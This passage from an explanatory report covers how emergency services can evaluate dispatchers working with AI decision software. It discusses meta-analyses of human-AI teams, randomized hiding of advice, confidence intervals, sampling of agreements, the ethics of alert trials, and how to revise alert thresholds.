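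The better of the two, staff or software, is a demanding standard, partly because researchers identify it after seeing the results. A control room about to buy software doesn't yet know which will be better.

Results varied greatly between experiments, and it mattered who was better at the task. When people were better than the AI alone, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI by 0.54. In one set of experiments, the same AI accuracy of 73% led to opposite results on different tasks:

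| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. This hypothesis would help explain the Swedish ambulance trial, where dispatchers found the ranking task hard and their overrides seem to have made the results worse.

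Combinations of a person and an AI did worse on decisions than on creative tasks such as writing. On decisions, they scored 0.27 lower than the better of the two alone. In over 95% of the systems, a person saw the AI's input and then made the whole decision. Only three experiments fixed in advance which parts of a task the person and the AI would each do. Their results were slightly positive, but there were too few to establish a benefit.

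Emergency services should be careful with these averages, because the experiments mostly scored overall accuracy. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend measures that include time, expense and the harm from different errors. They also note that involving people can make sense even when the AI is more accurate, if people prevent rare but very harmful mistakes.

Much of the AI in those experiments is now old, and the overall loss may already have been shrinking. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on how people supervise AI, notes that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect among its studies from 2022 and 2023. But a newer analysis by the 2024 team, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), covers only generative AI, such as language models, and again finds a loss. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53, based on 1,955 results from 420 papers. They did worse than the better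 of people alone and AI alone by 0.35, with a confidence interval from 0.18 to 0.52.

The second figure is based on only 171 results, because most researchers didn't test the AI alone. It shrinks to 0.20 when the most unusual experiments are excluded. The intervals from the two analyses overlap, so the larger loss doesn't show that people have become worse at using AI.

In the new analysis, combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task. Experiments in which the AI explained its output also showed larger gains over people working alone, whereas the 2024 analysis found no clear effect of explanations. Researchers didn't assign these features at random across experiments, so other differences between them could explain both patterns. Dividing tasks this way fits emergency work fairly well, since software can watch fifty cameras while the dispatcher questions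 the caller, but its benefit there needs a direct test.

AI agents did nearly all the work of the new analysis, from finding papers to extracting the numbers. An agent from a different company checked 30 papers at each stage. It agreed with 90% of the decisions on abstracts and 83% of those on full papers, and it found no wrong means, standard deviations or sample sizes. Vaccaro and colleagues also checked 30 papers at each stage. They call these checks small and warn that different models can make similar errors.

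### When the action hides the outcome

A crew that responds to a smoke report can usually see whether there is a fire. Other protective actions leave it unclear whether the threat was real. If an operator shuts down a chemical process because of a pressure alarm and no pipe bursts, the alarm may have been false or the shutdown may have worked.

Ben-Michael and colleagues faced this problem in bail decisions. A judge who requires cash bail can't find out what the defendant would have done without it. Their solution is to show the judge the AI's advice in a random half of cases and compare the two groups.

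In an invented example, operators at several chemical plants handle 2,000 pressure alarms and see the AI's advice on a randomly chosen half of them.

| | Advice hidden | Advice shown |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Kept running, and a pipe leaked | 20 | 12 |
| Kept running, and nothing leaked | 780 | 798 |
| Shut down, so the outcome is unknown | 200 | 190 |

Operators who saw the advice missed eight fewer leaks. Because the groups are random, each should contain about the same number of harmless alarms. The operators with advice kept operating through 18 more harmless alarms, so they must have shut down for about 18 fewer. The comparison shows that the advice reduced both kinds of error, even though nobody knows which shutdowns were needless. The comparison also doesn't require a record of initial assessments.

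The method requires that the advice changes the outcome only by changing the operator's decision, and that one case doesn't affect the next. The second condition fails if operators learn from the advice and apply it to later alarms, as dispatchers may have done in Copenhagen. The method also gives only a range for how well the AI would do alone, because when the operator decided to shut down and the AI disagreed, nobody sees what would have happened without the shutdown.

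Ben-Michael and colleagues applied the method to about 1,900 cases in Dane County, Wisconsin, where judges were given a risk score based on nine facts about the defendant in some cases but not others. The judges' decisions differed from the score's recommendation in 30% of cases when they didn't have the score and 25% when they did, but their error rate didn't improve significantly. The score alone tended to do worse than the judges, mainly because it recommended cash bail for too many people who would have caused no trouble. Only the method applies to emergency management, because the score is a simple formula and bail hearings aren't emergencies.

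### When nobody finds out the truth

Sometimes no method can establish the correct answer, for example when smoke has cleared before the crew arrives. Dropping these cases could bias the results, since brief, faint smoke is probably what people and software find hardest to assess. The service can report a range instead. If the control room had ten more reports that nobody could resolve, the joint decision would have been right in 167 to 177 of 210 cases, or 80% to 84%.

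The comparison with the dispatcher alone is less uncertain. When she kept her initial answer, she and the joint decision were either both right or both wrong, so not knowing the correct answer doesn't affect the comparison. If she switched in four of the ten incidents where the correct answer is unknown, the joint decision's lead of seven correct answers could be anything from three to eleven.

An expert who settles doubtful cases from a recording should not see the software's answer, because if it swayed her judgment, the software would look more accurate than it is.

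### How much 200 cases can prove

The dispatchers gained 15 correct answers by switching and lost 8, a net gain of 7 in 200, or 3.5 percentage points. To see how far chance could account for this, a reviewer can calculate a 95% confidence interval. The standard error is roughly the square root of the number of answers that changed between right and wrong, divided by the number of cases:

standard error = √(15 + 8) ÷ 200 = 4.8 ÷ 200 = 2.4 percentage points

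The interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of 3.5, from about −1.2 to 8.2. The software may have improved decisions considerably or made them slightly worse. The same calculation also can't show whether the joint decisions were better or worse than the software's alone, so these 200 cases don't justify removing the dispatchers' right to override it. Halving the margin of error would take 800 cases.

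The uncertainty is much greater for the cases that matter most, the fires that the software recognised and the dispatcher at first dismissed. Only six of the 200 cases were of this kind. She switched in four (67%), but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 96%.

Cases that aren't independent make this worse. If forty of the reports came from one faulty camera in one dry week, the service learns little more from them than from a few reports. Several control rooms can pool their cases if they use the same software version, the same thresholds and the same definition of a fire. They should still check each room's results separately, because a good average can hide one room where the software performs badly.

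Pooling incidents won't help much with evacuations, which are too rare and too different from each other. A service can instead give many duty officers files on the same past fires, like the files the outside panel uses, and record their answers before and after they see the forecast. This measures how officers use advice, but under less pressure than in a real fire.

### Which cases to check

Ten of the 33 wrong final decisions came from cases in which the dispatcher and the software agreed. A service that checked only disagreements would see how people choose between two answers, but it would miss these ten errors, which no override rule can correct.

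Checking every agreement is rarely practical. The control room could instead check all 50 disagreements and a random 30 of the 150 agreements, counting each sampled agreement as five. If the 150 agreements included ten shared errors, the sample would contain two on average, which gives the correct estimate of ten. But about one sample in ten would contain none, so finding no shared errors in the sample doesn't show that there are none among the 150.

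In a real control room, most agreements between the dispatcher and the AI are on calls that neither flagged, and few of these are shared misses. For cardiac arrests, checking ambulance and hospital records, as in shadow mode, is a more efficient way to find shared misses than checking calls at random. The service still needs some random checks, because those records may not include patients who never reached hospital.

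### Hiding alerts at random

Randomly hiding the AI's advice in some cases gives the clearest evidence of whether it helps, and researchers in Copenhagen did this with real emergency calls. But a dispatcher who doesn't see an alert may miss a cardiac arrest she would otherwise have caught. The caller hasn't agreed to take part, and there is no time to ask.

Hiding alerts for research is justifiable only until there is good evidence that they help. A new detector might distract dispatchers with false alarms and slow their response to other patients. A service that shows every alert from the first day may never find out whether this happens, leaving all later callers exposed to the risk. The justification is also weak when an alert comes with direct evidence of danger, and few schools would accept hiding a clear picture of a gun for research.

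An independent ethics committee should approve such a trial and agree in advance on the results that would end it early. The public should know the trial is running. The service also needs to examine interim results, since a large difference could appear long before the planned end.

Some alternatives withhold less. In a random half of calls, the system could delay the alert until the dispatcher records her assessment or thirty seconds pass. She would always get the alert, but the trial would measure only the effect of seeing it earlier. If a service can equip only four of its eight control rooms this year, it could choose the four by lot. Nobody would lose an alert they would otherwise have had, but with only eight rooms, differences between them could easily hide a modest effect.

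### Changing a threshold on the evidence

Services often reconsider a threshold after a bad outcome, when outcome bias makes it hardest to judge fairly. A fixed review date, such as the end of each fire season, avoids some of this bias. A service shouldn't wait for that date if the software is clearly malfunctioning.

The service should correct either the forecasts or the threshold, depending on which the evidence shows to be wrong. If only 2% of the fires with a 5% forecast reach the town, the service should recalibrate the forecasts and keep the 5% threshold. If an evacuation costs twice as much as planners assumed, the service should raise the threshold to 10%.

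The service can use a detector's stored scores to work out what a different alert threshold would have done. Suppose a lower threshold would have caught six more fires last year and raised 90 more false alarms, or 15 for each extra fire caught. Because six is a small count, the true average could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 13 a year, which means roughly 7 to 41 false alarms for each extra fire. If officials consider a missed fire a hundred times as bad as a false alarm, they can lower the threshold now, because the change is worthwhile anywhere in that range. If they consider it twenty times as bad, they should collect more cases first.

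Stored scores can't show how dispatchers will react to 90 more false alarms, so the service should keep measuring correct switching and correct holding after the change. It should also count results under the new setting separately from results under the old one. If the service lowers the threshold and retrains its dispatchers in the same month, it won't be able to tell which change affected their decisions.
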